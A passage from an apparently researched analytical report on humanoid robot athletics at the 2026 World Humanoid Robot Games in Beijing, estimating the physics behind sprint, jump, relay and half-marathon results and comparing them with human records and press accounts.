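The winning speed rose by a factor of 2.3 in a year, but the sideways acceleration rose by a factor of more than five. Rubber soles can probably provide enough grip for this, since it is only about half their limit. The acceleration in the last row leaves too little margin below that limit, which helps to explain why the sprinters could not keep running round the bend after their finish.

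These figures are slightly too high even for the 2025 track, because its innermost lane was an empty buffer. The four racing lanes were each 1.22 metres wide, and the radius at the middle of each lane ranged from about 26 to 33 metres. The same speed would have required an acceleration of 4.2 m/s² in the innermost racing lane and 3.3 m/s² in the outermost.

The organisers seem to have redrawn the track for 2026. A member of the Tiangong relay team told Zhang and colleagues that the robots' track was 2.1 metres wide, presumably meaning one lane, and Global Times reports that the four 400 metre finalists were in lanes 1 to 4. The new bend radius has not been published, but the hall is the same speed skating venue, which suits long straights and tight bends. Any radius in the range of the 2025 lanes would still have made the turn harder for the robots than for van Niekerk.

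A robot also has to locate the bend. In 2025 most autonomous robots steered by the white lane lines. In 2026, Beijing News explains, the robots carried a radar unit on their heads (probably lidar, which measures distances with laser light). They matched its readings to a three-dimensional map of the hall, which their teams had made before the races, and could then follow a path planned in advance.

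Small delays in turning matter much more at the new speeds. A robot that runs straight for a distance *s* after it should have started turning ends up about *s*²/2*r* outside its path, where *r* is the radius of the bend. A half-second delay puts it 11 centimetres off at the 2025 winner's speed and 57 centimetres off at 10.48 metres per second, enough to take it from the middle of a 1.22 metre lane almost to the edge. This may be one reason for the wider lanes.

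Under the 2025 rules, a robot that cut a bend would have lost more time than it saved. Moving one lane inwards for a whole bend shortens the run by 3.8 metres, which saves less than 0.4 seconds at the 2026 winner's speed, but the penalty was at least three seconds.

Yicai argues that map-based navigation matters more for practical work than the times do, because warehouses and disaster sites have no white lines to follow. This is only partly convincing, because a collapsed building can't be mapped in advance as a warehouse can, and the robots in Beijing ran in empty lanes with an existing map of the hall.

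Scott Walter, a robotics analyst at the investment fund RoboStrategy, was harsher in Live Science. He said the robots could only accelerate in a straight line, and could neither stop without crashing nor run the curve to slow down. That is a fair description of the sprint, but the 400 metres champion, which was the same model, ran the bends at speed and stopped upright.

### Why the robots hardly slowed down

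The robot that won the 1,500 metres had a higher average speed than the one that won the 400. Human runners do nothing like this:

| Distance | Best robot time | Robot's average speed | Human record pace | Robot's lead in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.57 m/s | 10.44 m/s | 11% |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 10.48 m/s | 9.30 m/s | 13% |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 10.59 m/s | 7.28 m/s | 45% |
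| Half-marathon, April 2026 | 50:26 | 6.97 m/s | 6.13 m/s | 14% |

The standing start explains part of this. In the simple model used above for the sprint, a robot that accelerates at 3 m/s² to 11 metres per second loses about 1.8 seconds compared with running at full speed from the first step. That is almost 5% of the winning time over 400 metres but little more than 1% over 1,500. Without this lost time, the winners would have averaged about 11.0 metres per second over 400 metres and 10.7 over 1,500, making the longer race slightly slower.

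The robots' 3% drop in speed is much smaller than the human drop of 22%. Human muscles can work at close to full power only briefly, because their fastest sources of energy run down and the chemical by-products of hard effort weaken them. Over 1,500 metres, most of the energy has to come from processes that use oxygen, which the heart and lungs can supply only at a limited rate.

Over two minutes, a battery can deliver almost the same power at the end as at the start, if it is large enough and the electronics can handle the current. The motors do get hotter, and the heat produced in their windings rises with the square of the current, and so roughly with the square of the torque. But metal takes time to warm up, so in a short race a motor can produce heat faster than it gets rid of it, as long as the robot finishes before the motor overheats.

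Han told Global Times that overloaded hip joints were much less of a concern over 100 and 400 metres than in a half-marathon. He did not mention the 1,500 metres, but the times suggest that the same is true of that race.

The comparison between the two races is uncertain because different teams won them with different machines, and each team chose how fast to run. A faster setting in the 400 metres might have produced a better time, or a fall. But Lightning shows the same pattern, averaging 10.14 metres per second in its best 400 metres in the final and 9.99 in its 1,500 metres.

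### The half-marathons

Beijing E-Town held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. At 21.1 kilometres, the race was long enough for heat and battery capacity to matter. Tiangong Ultra won in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds against robots from 19 other teams, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Its average speed was 7.9 kilometres per hour, a gentle jog and about two thirds of its top speed at the time. Several other robots needed human help or a substitute to complete the course, according to Yang's *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (2025).

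A year later Honor's Lightning won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, more than three times as fast. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) compares this with the human record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before. Other Honor robots came second and third, and Wang, in *[In Photos] Robots Finish World's Second Half Marathon for Androids*, reports that several robots finished in under an hour.

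Autonomy was optional in the 2026 half-marathon, and about 38% of the teams had chosen it by March, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). Remote-controlled robots ran on the same course, but the organisers multiplied their times by 1.2 and left autonomous times unchanged, according to qisuen.cn's *2026亦庄半马,中国人形机器人,跑赢了全人类!*, which also states that all three medallists were autonomous. The website is obscure, but its winning time and its account of Honor's clean sweep match Global Times'. If it is right about the weighting, a remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in under 42:02 to beat Lightning, whose 50:26 was not reduced by a bonus as Tiangong Ultra's 21.50 seconds in the 2025 sprint was.

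The organisers penalised teams for changing batteries but did not ban it. Energy is a constraint at this distance. A robot that drew an illustrative 5 kilowatts at racing speed would use 0.2 kilowatt-hours in a 1,500 metre race, but 4.2 kilowatt-hours in 50 minutes 26 seconds. A lithium battery with that capacity weighs about 20 kilograms, and Tiangong Ultra weighed 55 kilograms in total in 2025. A long-distance robot therefore has to run at lower power, carry a lot of extra weight or stop for a new battery.

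The other constraint is heat, which People's Daily described in April as a constant problem over the distance. After 50 minutes, starting cold no longer helps a motor, which has to shed heat about as fast as it produces it.

Lightning's average speed in the half-marathon was 30% lower than in the 1,500 metres at the Games. The human records differ by only 16%, so on these figures robots lose more speed than people do over longer distances. The comparison is unfair to Lightning, because Honor lengthened its legs between the half-marathon in April and the Games in August, and probably improved much else. A fairer test may come at the next half-marathon, which Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* lists for 18 April 2027.

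## The standing high jump and long jump

The Tianzhuo team won the standing high jump on 25 August 2026 with 3.40 metres, using an X-Humanoid robot. The 2025 winner jumped 0.956 metres. In the standing long jump, the best mark rose from 1.25 to 4.83 metres. The organisers also added a separate long jump in 2026, apparently with a run-up. The best robot in that event reached 7.97 metres, almost a metre short of the human record.

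### The display jump and the final

The 2.88 metres in Live Science's list of records was a jump of 2.8843 metres that a Tiangong Ultra made outside competition on the opening night. 王 (2026), in *视频｜远超人类，机器人跳高跳出2.8843米*, places it in a display segment of the evening. Beijing News' *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) calls it a demonstration item and contrasts it with the 100 metre heat that another Tiangong Ultra won that night. TMTPost's *超越人类最好成绩，中国机器人原地起跳2.88米*, relaying the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a performance before the opening ceremony.

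*百米9.39秒、400米39.7秒、跳高2.8843米！机器人集体"开挂"，一晚连破三项人类纪录* (李 and 赵, 2026) calls the mark a warm-up result. This is weaker evidence, because the article also uses that label for the 100 and 400 metre heats, which were real races. But the other accounts agree closely enough to settle the question.

The competition took place three days later. Tianzhuo won the final with 3.4 metres, according to CRI's *로봇 제자리 높이뛰기 최고성적 3.4미터 달성* (2026), and Xinhua's closing report gives 3.40. Live Science seems to have missed this result, although it includes the sprint final held a day later.

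| Date | Robot | Height | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Robotera L7 | 0.956 m | Winning jump at the first Games |
| 17 August 2026 | Unitree "Superman" | 2 m | Company video |
| 22 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 2.8843 m | Opening-night display |
| 25 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra (Tianzhuo) | 3.40 m | Final |

Sources differ slightly on the first and last rows. Beijing News names the L7, made by the Chinese company Robotera, as the 2025 winner but gives its jump as 96.6 centimetres. Xinhua and the Beijing Municipal Government both give 95.641 centimetres, which is more likely to be the official figure. Some reports cut that figure short to 0.95 metres, and others round it to 0.96.

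Global Times' *China’s humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026) credits Team Tiangong in the 2026 final. Zhang and colleagues credited Tianzhuo in the same newspaper a day later, and CRI also credits Tianzhuo. The first report may have used the robot's name instead of the team's.

Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reports that Unitree's new robot jumped two metres from the ground and landed steadily. It doesn't explain how the company measured the jump, which makes this result the hardest to compare with the others. If Unitree used the same method as the Games, the best known standing jump by a humanoid rose by 1.4 metres in eight days. Most of that increase probably reflects different teams revealing what they had already built.

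Beijing Youth Daily's commentary *人形机器人破纪录，折射中国科创迭代加速度* (24 August 2026) took the opening-night jump as a sign that Chinese humanoids had moved beyond one-off laboratory demonstrations to stable, repeatable performance. That was premature, since the jump was also a one-off demonstration. The final is better evidence, because X-Humanoid's robots jumped half a metre higher in competition. The reports give no heights for the other medallists, so it is unclear how many other robots came close.

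### How officials measured the height

The 2025 rulebook of the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee is the fullest description of the event. Some of its conditions demonstrably carried over to 2026, while others may have changed:

| Condition | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Both feet, from a standstill | Still a standing jump; details not reported |
| Area | 3 m square | Not reported |
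| Landing | Steady, inside the square | Referees judged the landing |
| Height | Lowest part of the body at the top of the jump | Tag at the lowest point of the body |
| Attempts | Three, best one counts | Not reported |
| Springs and launching devices | Banned | Not reported |
| Control | Remote or autonomous | Autonomous |

For 2025, the committee's list of events gives the high jump an area of two metres by five, the same as for the long jump, but the detailed rules describe a three-metre square. The list probably repeats the long jump's dimensions by mistake.

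The entry on control is based on what Wang Haihua, a deputy general manager of X-Humanoid, told Beijing Youth Daily for *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026). He said the autonomy requirement exempted only the obstacle races, so it covered the jumps. The requirement makes little difference to a standing jump, because an operator can decide when the robot jumps but can't steer the push from the ground, which lasts a fraction of a second. The 2025 heights were also unweighted, so heights are easier to compare across the two years than sprint times are.

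Cui Jie, the high jump referee, told Global Times that in 2026 the robot carries a chip or tag at the lowest point of its body, and an instrument scans it to find the height reached. This is the 2025 method in principle, but the tag could introduce an error. The lowest point of a standing robot is the sole of its foot. If the robot folds its lower legs backwards in the air, its knees can be lower than its feet, and a tag on the foot would then give too high a reading. The error could not be much more than the length of the lower leg, about 40 centimetres on a robot of this size. In the worst case, the winner's whole body was about three metres off the ground, still higher than on the opening night.

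Officials also seem to have had some kind of measuring scale. Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026) quotes Chen Bin, who supervised the athletics, wondering what would happen if a robot jumped beyond the top of it. How the scale and the tag worked together is unclear. In any case, the published heights are too precise. The figure of 95.641 centimetres goes down to hundredths of a millimetre, and a rubber sole changes shape by more than that when the robot lifts it off the floor.

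### Take-off speed and power

A robot can raise its lowest point in two ways. It can throw its whole body upwards, and it can fold its legs while it is in the air. The measured height *C* is therefore

*C* = *h* + *r*,

where *h* is how far the centre of mass rises after the feet leave the ground, and *r* is how far the robot draws its feet up towards its centre of mass. Only *h* depends on how hard the robot pushed off. The speed it needs at take-off is

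*v* = √(2*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

X-Humanoid hasn't published *r* for the winning jump, but 0.6 metres is a reasonable guess for a tall robot. Unitree's Superman has legs 85 centimetres long, and a robot of that build could fold away most of that length. If *r* was 0.6 metres, the winner's centre of mass rose 2.8 metres, and the robot left the ground at √(2 × 9.81 × 2.8), or about 7.4 metres per second.

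| Jump | Height | Rise of centre of mass | Take-off speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L7, 2025 | 0.956 m | 0.36 m | 2.6 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, opening night | 2.884 m | 2.28 m | 6.7 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, final | 3.40 m | 2.80 m | 7.4 m/s |

The guess about how far the robot drew up its feet has little effect on the estimated take-off speed in the final. The robot took off at 7.7 metres per second if it drew them up by only 0.4 metres, and at 7.1 metres per second if it drew them up by 0.8 metres. The guess matters much more for the 2025 jump, where folding the legs could have produced more than half of the height. If the L7 folded its legs by only 0.3 metres, its centre of mass rose by 0.66 metres and it took off at 3.6 metres per second.

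The winning height rose by a factor of 3.6. The energy of a jump per kilogram of robot, which is proportional to *h* alone, rose by a factor of four to eight, depending on how far the L7 folded its legs.

The jump required a lot of power. If the robot pushed off from a crouch over half a metre, it had to accelerate at about 55 m/s² for 0.135 seconds to reach 7.4 metres per second, and its feet pressed on the ground with 6.6 times its weight. If it still weighed 55 kilograms, as Tiangong Ultra did in 2025, its legs did about 1,800 joules of work in that time. The average power was therefore 13 kilowatts, and the peak would have been higher.

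The ban on springs matters because the push is so short. A small motor can't deliver 13 kilowatts, but it could wind up a spring at one kilowatt for 1.8 seconds, and the spring could then release the energy all at once, so the event would reward the best spring mechanism. The ban makes the height depend mainly on how much power the leg motors can deliver in about a tenth of a second. Guo Yijie of X-Humanoid told Beijing News that the company had given Tiangong Ultra stronger and faster joints since 2025. This explanation assumes that the ban on springs still applied in 2026, and there is no sign that the organisers dropped it.

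Global Times reports that Little Milk Bottle, the smallest robot at the Games, is 80 centimetres tall, weighs about 13 kilograms and jumped about 19 centimetres. Jumping is harder for a small robot, made in this case by Gaoqing Power, because its short legs have less length to fold and push off over a shorter distance. The shorter push-off gives it less time to put the same energy into each kilogram of its body, so it needs more power per kilogram to reach the same height.

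The robot was in the air for 1.5 seconds and landed at about its takeoff speed of 7.4 metres per second, as if it had stepped off a ledge 2.8 metres high. If it bent its legs by half a metre to absorb the impact, they again had to bear an average of 6.6 times its weight.

It also had to jump almost straight up. A robot that jumps from the middle of a three-metre square has about 1.3 metres to spare in each direction, allowing for the length of its feet. To stay inside the square during a 1.5-second jump, it can drift at no more than 0.9 metres per second, so it has to take off within about 7 degrees of the vertical. The L7 was in the air for only about half a second in 2025, so it could have taken off at 40 degrees from the vertical without leaving the square, though it would have been unlikely to land steadily.

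The sprinters could crash after the finish and keep their times, but under the 2025 rules a high jump counted only if the robot landed steadily. Cui's account suggests that landing still mattered in 2026, though he didn't say whether a fall invalidated the jump or only counted against it.

Guo described the high jump as a test of how well a robot can imitate whole-body movements, which it would need to do to copy any complex human action. The jump does partly test this, since the legs, trunk and arms have to work together to within a few degrees. But the robot performs one rehearsed movement on an empty floor, so a good jump doesn't show that it could copy an unfamiliar movement.

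### Comparison with human high jumpers

Javier Sotomayor of Cuba set the human high jump record of 2.45 metres in Salamanca in July 1993. Unlike the robots, which had no run-up, he ran to the bar on a curve and took off from one foot, which let him turn some of his forward speed into height.

The two events also measure different things. Sotomayor cleared a bar using the Fosbury flop, in which the jumper goes over backwards, head first, with an arched back. While the hips are above the bar, the head and lower legs can hang below it, so the jumper's whole body is never above the bar at once. The robot, however, had to get its whole body above 3.40 metres at the same time.

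The rise of the centre of mass gives a common measure for the two jumps. In a flop, the centre of mass can pass at about the height of the bar or slightly below it. Sotomayor was about 1.95 metres tall, and a jumper of that height has a centre of mass about 1.35 metres above the ground at take-off. His centre of mass therefore rose roughly 1.1 metres, compared with 2.8 metres for the robot.

The centre of mass of a 1.8 metre robot with its legs stretched out is probably about a metre above the ground, so the winner's would have peaked at about 3.8 metres. If the robot could arch over a bar as well as Sotomayor did, it might clear one at about that height. It is doubtful that a machine with a stiff trunk could do this, but the estimate shows that the Games' way of measuring puts the robots at a disadvantage. The differences between the events make the robot's jump more impressive, and the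 headlines that put it above the human record were fair.

A better comparison is with people who jump from a standstill. TMTPost wrongly gives 2.45 metres as the best human jump from two feet without a run-up. 王 puts the human standing record at about 1.6 metres. Yicai's report implies about 1.7, because it puts Superman's two metres some 30 centimetres above the human record. Neither names an athlete. Both figures probably refer to jumps onto a raised platform, since people have gone higher over a bar. The standing high jump was an Olympic event until 1912, and Ray Ewry of the United States won it in 1900 with 1.655 metres. The best mark since then is usually given as the 1.90 metres that Rune Almén of Sweden cleared in 1980.

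| Jump | Height | Run-up | What has to be above the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianzhuo's robot, 2026 | 3.40 m | No | Whole body at once |
| Best human jump onto a platform | about 1.7 m | No | Whole body at once |
| Almén, 1980 | 1.90 m | No | Each part as it crosses the bar |
| Sotomayor, 1993 | 2.45 m | Yes | Each part as it crosses the bar |

The platform jump is the closest human equivalent to the robots' event. The jumper starts from a standstill and has to get both feet above the platform's edge. By that comparison, the robot jumped twice as high as any person has. The L7 jumped 0.956 metres in 2025, a little more than half the human record, so robots overtook the best human jumpers within a year.

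### The standing long jump

In the standing long jump, the robot starts behind a line and jumps forwards from both feet. Under the 2025 rules, officials measured from the line to the nearest point where the robot's body landed, such as a heel, a hand or its bottom. Each robot had three attempts, and touching the line was a foul. Of the jumps, this event is the most similar to its human version.

In the standing long jump, the best robot in 2025 reached only 1.25 metres, which most healthy adults could beat. Shenzhen News' *百米新纪录8.64秒！* (2026) credits Tiangong Ultra with a jump of 4.83 metres in 2026. That is 1.10 metres, or 29%, farther than the longest known standing jump by a human. The American football player Byron Jones set that mark of 3.73 metres in 2015, at a testing camp for players hoping to turn professional. Ewry jumped 3.47 metres in 1904, when the event was still part of the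 Olympics.

A jump of 4.83 metres would have been invalid on the 2025 course, where the landing area was four metres long and a robot that put a foot outside it got no result. The organisers must have lengthened it to at least about five metres. Four metres was enough in 2025, when the winner used less than a third of it.

It is unclear how the organisers tightened the take-off rule in 2026. The old rule required both feet to leave the ground together from behind the line, but it did not specify whether the robot could take a step or a small hop first. That could matter a lot, because a robot in the air for 0.9 seconds gains 90 centimetres from every extra metre per second of forward speed. If the new rule banned a preliminary step or hop, robots jumped under stricter conditions in 2026 than in 2025, and the rise from 1.25 to 4.83 metres slightly understates how much they improved.

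The take-off speed follows from the distance, as it does for the high jump. A body that leaves the ground at speed *v* and at an angle of 45 degrees, and lands at the same height, travels *v*²/*g*. A jumper gains some extra distance *b* by leaning forwards at take-off and reaching ahead with its feet when it lands, so

*D* = *v*²/*g* + *b*, and therefore *v* = √(*g*(*D* − *b*)).

If leaning and reaching added half a metre to the jump (*b* = 0.5 m), the winner took off at 2.7 metres per second in 2025 and at 6.5 in 2026. The 2026 figure would be 6.9 if they added nothing and 6.1 if they added a full metre.

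All of these speeds are below the 7.4 metres per second of the high jump, even though the same model seems to have set both marks. At 7.4 metres per second and 45 degrees, it would have flown 5.6 metres before adding anything for its posture. One likely reason it fell short is grip. A robot that pushes off at 45 degrees over half a metre and reaches 6.5 metres per second presses backwards on the ground about three quarters as hard as it presses down. That ratio is not far below the limit for rubber soles, so a harder push at a flatter angle would risk a slip.

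The landing is the other likely reason. The robot lands moving forward at about 4.6 metres per second. If its feet are too far ahead, it falls backwards, and the officials measure to its hand or bottom. If they aren't far enough ahead, it loses distance and tips forwards. So a team that wants a valid jump may well choose a slower one.

### The long jump with a run-up

The 2026 programme also had an event called simply the long jump, which Wang listed as a new event. The Tianjiao team won it on 23 August with 7.97 metres, according to Xinhua, and LaPresse's *World Humanoid Robot Games, l'oro nel salto in lungo* (2026) gives the same distance. Beijing Youth Daily reports that Tiangong Ultras took the first four places. This was probably a running jump, because the Chinese name is the usual one for the running event and the winning distance is more than three metres beyond the best standing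 jump, but none of these accounts describes the run-up.

The 1.25 metres recorded in 2025 was a standing jump, so it should be compared with the 4.83 metres recorded in the standing event in 2026, an improvement by a factor of 3.9. A photograph in People's Daily confirms that the standing event was held again in 2026. Beijing Municipal Government instead set the 2025 figure beside jumps of more than seven metres from a different event in 2026, which made the improvement look nearly sixfold.

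| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Best human mark (men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.73 m |
| Long jump with a run-up | no such event | 7.97 m | 8.95 m |

Mike Powell of the United States has held the human record of 8.95 metres since 1991, so people are still ahead in the running long jump. Few reports mention the 7.97-metre jump. Shenzhen News, which used pictures and video from X-Humanoid's shareholder UBTech, leaves it out but lists five world records for Tiangong Ultra, including the standing long jump.

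The result looks poor beside the robots' other marks. A robot that took off at 10 metres per second forwards and 7.4 metres per second upwards would stay in the air for 1.5 seconds and land about 15 metres away. But it can't reach both speeds at once, because a fast runner's foot is on the ground so briefly.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose the robot runs at speed *u* and its last foot stays on the ground while the body travels a distance *s*. The contact lasts *s*/*u*. If the leg pushes upwards with an average force of *F*, and the robot's weight is *W*, the robot gains an upward speed of *g*(*F*/*W* − 1)*s*/*u*. Its time in the air is twice that speed divided by *g*, and multiplying by *u* gives the distance:

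*D* = 2*s*(*F*/*W* − 1).

The running speed cancels out because a faster robot covers more ground for each second in the air but has less time to push off, so it spends less time in the air. With *s* = 1 metre, a jump of 7.97 metres needs an average force of about five times the robot's weight on one leg. The winning high jump needed 6.6 times the robot's weight, spread over two legs.

Human long jumpers benefit from running faster because they plant the last foot well ahead of the body with the leg nearly straight. The leg then works somewhat like a vaulter's pole and turns some of the forward motion upwards, so the muscles don't have to supply all of the force by shortening. A robot could do the same in principle, but the impact would go straight into its knee and hip gears. If Tianjiao's robot used a bent leg and relied on its motors for lift, running faster would have added little to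 its 7.97 metres.

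## The relay, football and other contests between robots

Most of the record-setting robots had a lane or a patch of floor to themselves. In the relay, football, table tennis and fighting, robots also had to cope with other moving robots, and the results were much weaker.

### The 4 × 100 metre relay

Team Tiangong won the relay on 25 August 2026 because no other team finished. CCTV reports that 22 teams entered, in five heats, and that only Tiangong completed a valid race and reached the final.

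Reports disagree on the winning time in the relay. CCTV gives 2:20.79. Global Times gave 4:11.44 on the same day, and Zhang and colleagues repeated that figure in the newspaper a day later. CCTV is probably right. On 24 August, the day before the relay, Zhang and Chen had reported 4:11.44 in Global Times as the Tianjiao team's winning time in the 400 metre obstacle race. It is much more likely that the newspaper attached the obstacle time to the relay by mistake than that both races were won in the same time to the hundredth of a second.

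Even 2:20.79 is slow, over 100 seconds longer than the 38.15 seconds a single Tiangong Ultra had taken to run the same distance two days earlier. Human relay teams gain time by sharing the distance, because three of the four runners are already moving when they take over. Jamaica's men set the human record of 36.84 seconds in 2012, about a second and a half less than four times Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58.

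Four Tiangong Ultras that each ran 100 metres from a standing start in 9.39 seconds, the time from the opening night, would take a total of 37.6 seconds, so standing starts don't explain the robots' slow time. The team must have run well below racing speed, waited at the exchanges, fallen or taken penalties, but it is unclear which.

*Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Unitree's robots won the relay in 2025. They were probably faster than Tiangong was in 2026. The two Unitree H1s in the 2025 sprint final took 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, so four of them would have needed roughly 93 seconds of running. They would have been slower than Tiangong only if they lost more than 45 seconds to exchanges or penalties. If they didn't, the relay was the only flat race in which the winning time got worse in 2026.

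That wouldn't necessarily mean the robots were worse at it. Teams could steer their relay robots by remote control in 2025, but in 2026 the robots had to run autonomously. A person can see two robots converging and slow one of them down. Without that help, the robots have to detect each other or follow a very accurate plan.

### How robots exchange without a baton

Robots run the relay without a baton. Under the 2025 rules of the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee, two robots completed an exchange when any parts of their bodies overlapped inside a zone 30 metres long and 2.44 metres wide. The zone consisted of the team's racing lane and the empty buffer lane outside it, and the second robot could start anywhere in the zone. CCTV describes the same method and zone length for 2026.

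A missed exchange in 2025 cost time but didn't end the race:

| What went wrong in 2025 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The first robot entered the zone, but the two failed to overlap | 10 s |
| The second robot was about to leave as the first entered | 30 s |
| The second robot had left before the first entered | 60 s |

CCTV's reference to a "valid" race suggests a missed exchange may have disqualified a team in 2026. That would help explain why 21 of the 22 teams failed, though Global Times reports only that they ran into problems during the race.

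Shan Songjunjie, a member of Team Tiangong, told Global Times that the exchange was the hardest part of the relay. The track was only 2.1 metres wide, and two large robots that kept to their planned paths could easily collide. If each robot is 60 centimetres wide including its arms, two side by side leave 90 centimetres free, or 30 centimetres between them and 30 on either side. A robot running at 10 metres per second and two degrees off course would close a 30-centimetre gap in 0.9 seconds.

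The committee's 2025 overlap rule allowed a cautious team to leave the second robot standing at the edge of the lane until the first drew level. The first robot would still have to pass without clipping the second, then brake without falling into its path. Shan said the relay had taught the team about acceleration, deceleration and coordination at high speed, which suggests that its robots didn't simply wait for each other.

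The relay robots were almost certainly the same model that set the running records. A photo caption in a Live Science article identifies robots from "Team Tiangong Ultra" in the relay final. In the same article, Scott Walter, the analyst who criticised the sprinters' braking, said the record-setting robots couldn't run the relay because they had no hands for the hand-off. He may have been joking, but the claim is wrong, as the exchange doesn't require hands.

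It is less clear whether any of the robots that set individual records took part. Team Tiangong had also won the large-group 400 metres, so that champion may well have been one of the four relay robots. The 8.64-second sprinter belonged to another team, Tianjiao. In 2025 up to four teams could combine their robots for a relay, but there is no sign that Tianjiao lent its sprinter to Tiangong.

### Football

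A football robot has to react to other robots throughout the match. It usually starts with a camera image, in which a neural network picks out the ball, the goalposts, the white lines and the other players. The robot can estimate its distance from the ball, *d*, from the height of its camera, *h*, and the angle *θ* at which it looks down at the ball:

*d* = *h*/tan *θ*.

Estimating the ball's distance from the camera angle works much better when the ball is close. With a camera 1.1 metres above the pitch, an error of one degree in the angle shifts the estimate by about 3.5 centimetres for a ball one metre away and about 40 centimetres for a ball five metres away. A walking robot's head can easily tilt by a degree, so the software has to correct for the movement and combine several images.

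The robot then uses the lines and goalposts to work out its position, and exchanges information with its teammates by radio. Teams commonly send whichever robot can reach the ball soonest, while the others cover the goal or look for space. If the robots' estimates are poor or their messages arrive late, two teammates may both go for the ball. Opponents don't share their plans, so at least one robot from each side is usually heading for the same spot.

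In 2025, football robots converged on the ball, collided and fell over one another. Better planning can keep teammates apart, but it can't prevent collisions between opponents going for the ball. To cope with those, robots need better balance and the ability to get up quickly.

Booster Robotics, a Chinese company, entered its T2 robot in the large-size football event in 2026. Cheng Hao of Booster told Zhang and colleagues that the T2 has more onboard computing power than the previous year's T1, and takes 100 milliseconds from seeing the goal to deciding where to shoot. In that time, a ball rolling at three metres per second moves 30 centimetres, and an opponent walking at one metre per second moves 10 centimetres. That is quick enough for a shot at a stationary goal, but the 100 milliseconds doesn't include the time the robot needs to step up to the ball, balance on one leg and kick. Cheng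 didn't give a time for the T1, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Accounts of how well the robots played differ sharply. A week before the Games, the Beijing Municipal Government promised dribbling, powerful shots and diving saves. On the second day, RTHK's *World Humanoid Robot Games dazzle fans in Beijing* (2026) described clunky, barely defended goals and a toddler-sized robot that kicked the ball over knee-high barriers and off the pitch. The city was advertising tickets, so RTHK's description is the better evidence, at least for the small robots, though larger ones may have played better. Neither account shows whether collisions became less common.

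The first Games, in 2025, had both three-a-side and five-a-side football, so the city was wrong to write in its notice of 25 August that football had moved up from three-a-side in 2025 to five-a-side in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua wins inaugural 5v5 soccer championship at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025) reports that its Hephaestus team beat a joint German team, HTWK Robots + Nao Devils, 1–0 in the five-a-side final. The 2026 Games added a seven-a-side exhibition match on the opening night and, apparently, the separate event for large robots.

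It is unclear who won the 2026 football finals. iFeng's account of the final medal table lists HTWK Robots, the Dutch team whIRLwind Amsterdam and Italy's SPQR Team among the foreign medallists. All three are robot football teams, so they probably won their medals in football, but iFeng doesn't give the events or medal colours.

Nobody could steer the football robots in 2026. The five-a-side matches in 2025 were also fully autonomous, according to CGTN's *World's first humanoid robot games wrap up in Beijing* (2025). Harold Ruiter, the Dutch participant whom Global Times calls a human operator, presumably started and looked after his team's robots rather than steering them. Football is therefore one of the few events whose method of control didn't change between the two Games. Its scores are hard to compare across years, though, because they depend as much on the opponents as on the team.

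### Obstacle races, new sports and fighting

| Event | Result in 2026 | Could a person steer? | Comparison with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m obstacle race | Tianjiao won in 4:11.44 | Yes | None; only a 100 m version in 2025 |
| Weightlifting | Golds in two classes; weights unknown | No | None; new event |
| Table tennis | 12 teams; winner unknown | No | None; new event |
| Kickboxing and freestyle fighting | Finals at 40 kg and 58 kg in freestyle | Unclear | Kickboxing held, but no measured marks |

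Tianjiao's time of 4:11.44 is an average of 1.6 metres per second (5.7 kilometres per hour), about a brisk walking pace. Zhang and Chen report that the Shanghai company AgiBot came second and Team Tiangong third. They appear to identify the winning robot as a Tiangong Omni, the model that won the small-group 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. If so, the same model took five and a half times as long with obstacles.

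The course is difficult partly because a robot that comes off a slope badly may reach the next obstacle in the wrong position, whereas a robot that wobbles on a flat track has many identical steps in which to recover. Li Delong, a motion-control engineer at AgiBot, told Yicai that most mistakes happened on consecutive slopes, while weaving between poles and while crawling through a passage. One robot began to twitch while crossing an obstacle on its back. Guo Yijie of X-Humanoid told Zhang and Chen that falls were normal in this event, and that his team also trained its robots to get up again.

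The crawling passage wasn't among the ten obstacles in the 2025 rules for the 100 metre race, so the test has changed. In 2025, a robot that knocked over a pole had to go back and repeat that obstacle, but it could skip any of four others, including the hurdle and the spiral stairs, and have two and a half minutes added to its time for each. Two robots with similar times could therefore have completed quite different sets of obstacles.

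Unitree almost certainly won the obstacle race in 2025. Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) reports that Unitree won four gold medals in running events. Qiao names three of them (the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay), and Tiangong Ultra won the sprint, which leaves only the obstacle race for the fourth.

Operators could still steer their robots in the obstacle races. Working close to a moving robot can be risky, and Yicai reports that one knocked a person over during the 2025 athletics events.

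Weightlifting and the tug-of-war were new in 2026, according to Dou (2026), in *Competitors at 2026 'Robot Olympics' to Quadruple From Last Year's Inaugural Edition*. The organisers scheduled the lightweight and heavyweight weightlifting finals for the evening of 24 August. The weights lifted seem not to have been published, so the event has no usable record.

A lifting mark would depend on balance as well as on motor strength. Suppose a robot of mass *M* holds a bar at a horizontal distance *x* in front of its ankles. Its toes reach a distance *f* in front of the ankles, and it leans back until its own centre of mass is a distance *b* behind them. It tips forwards if the bar is heavier than

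*m* = *M*(*f* + *b*)/(*x* − *f*).

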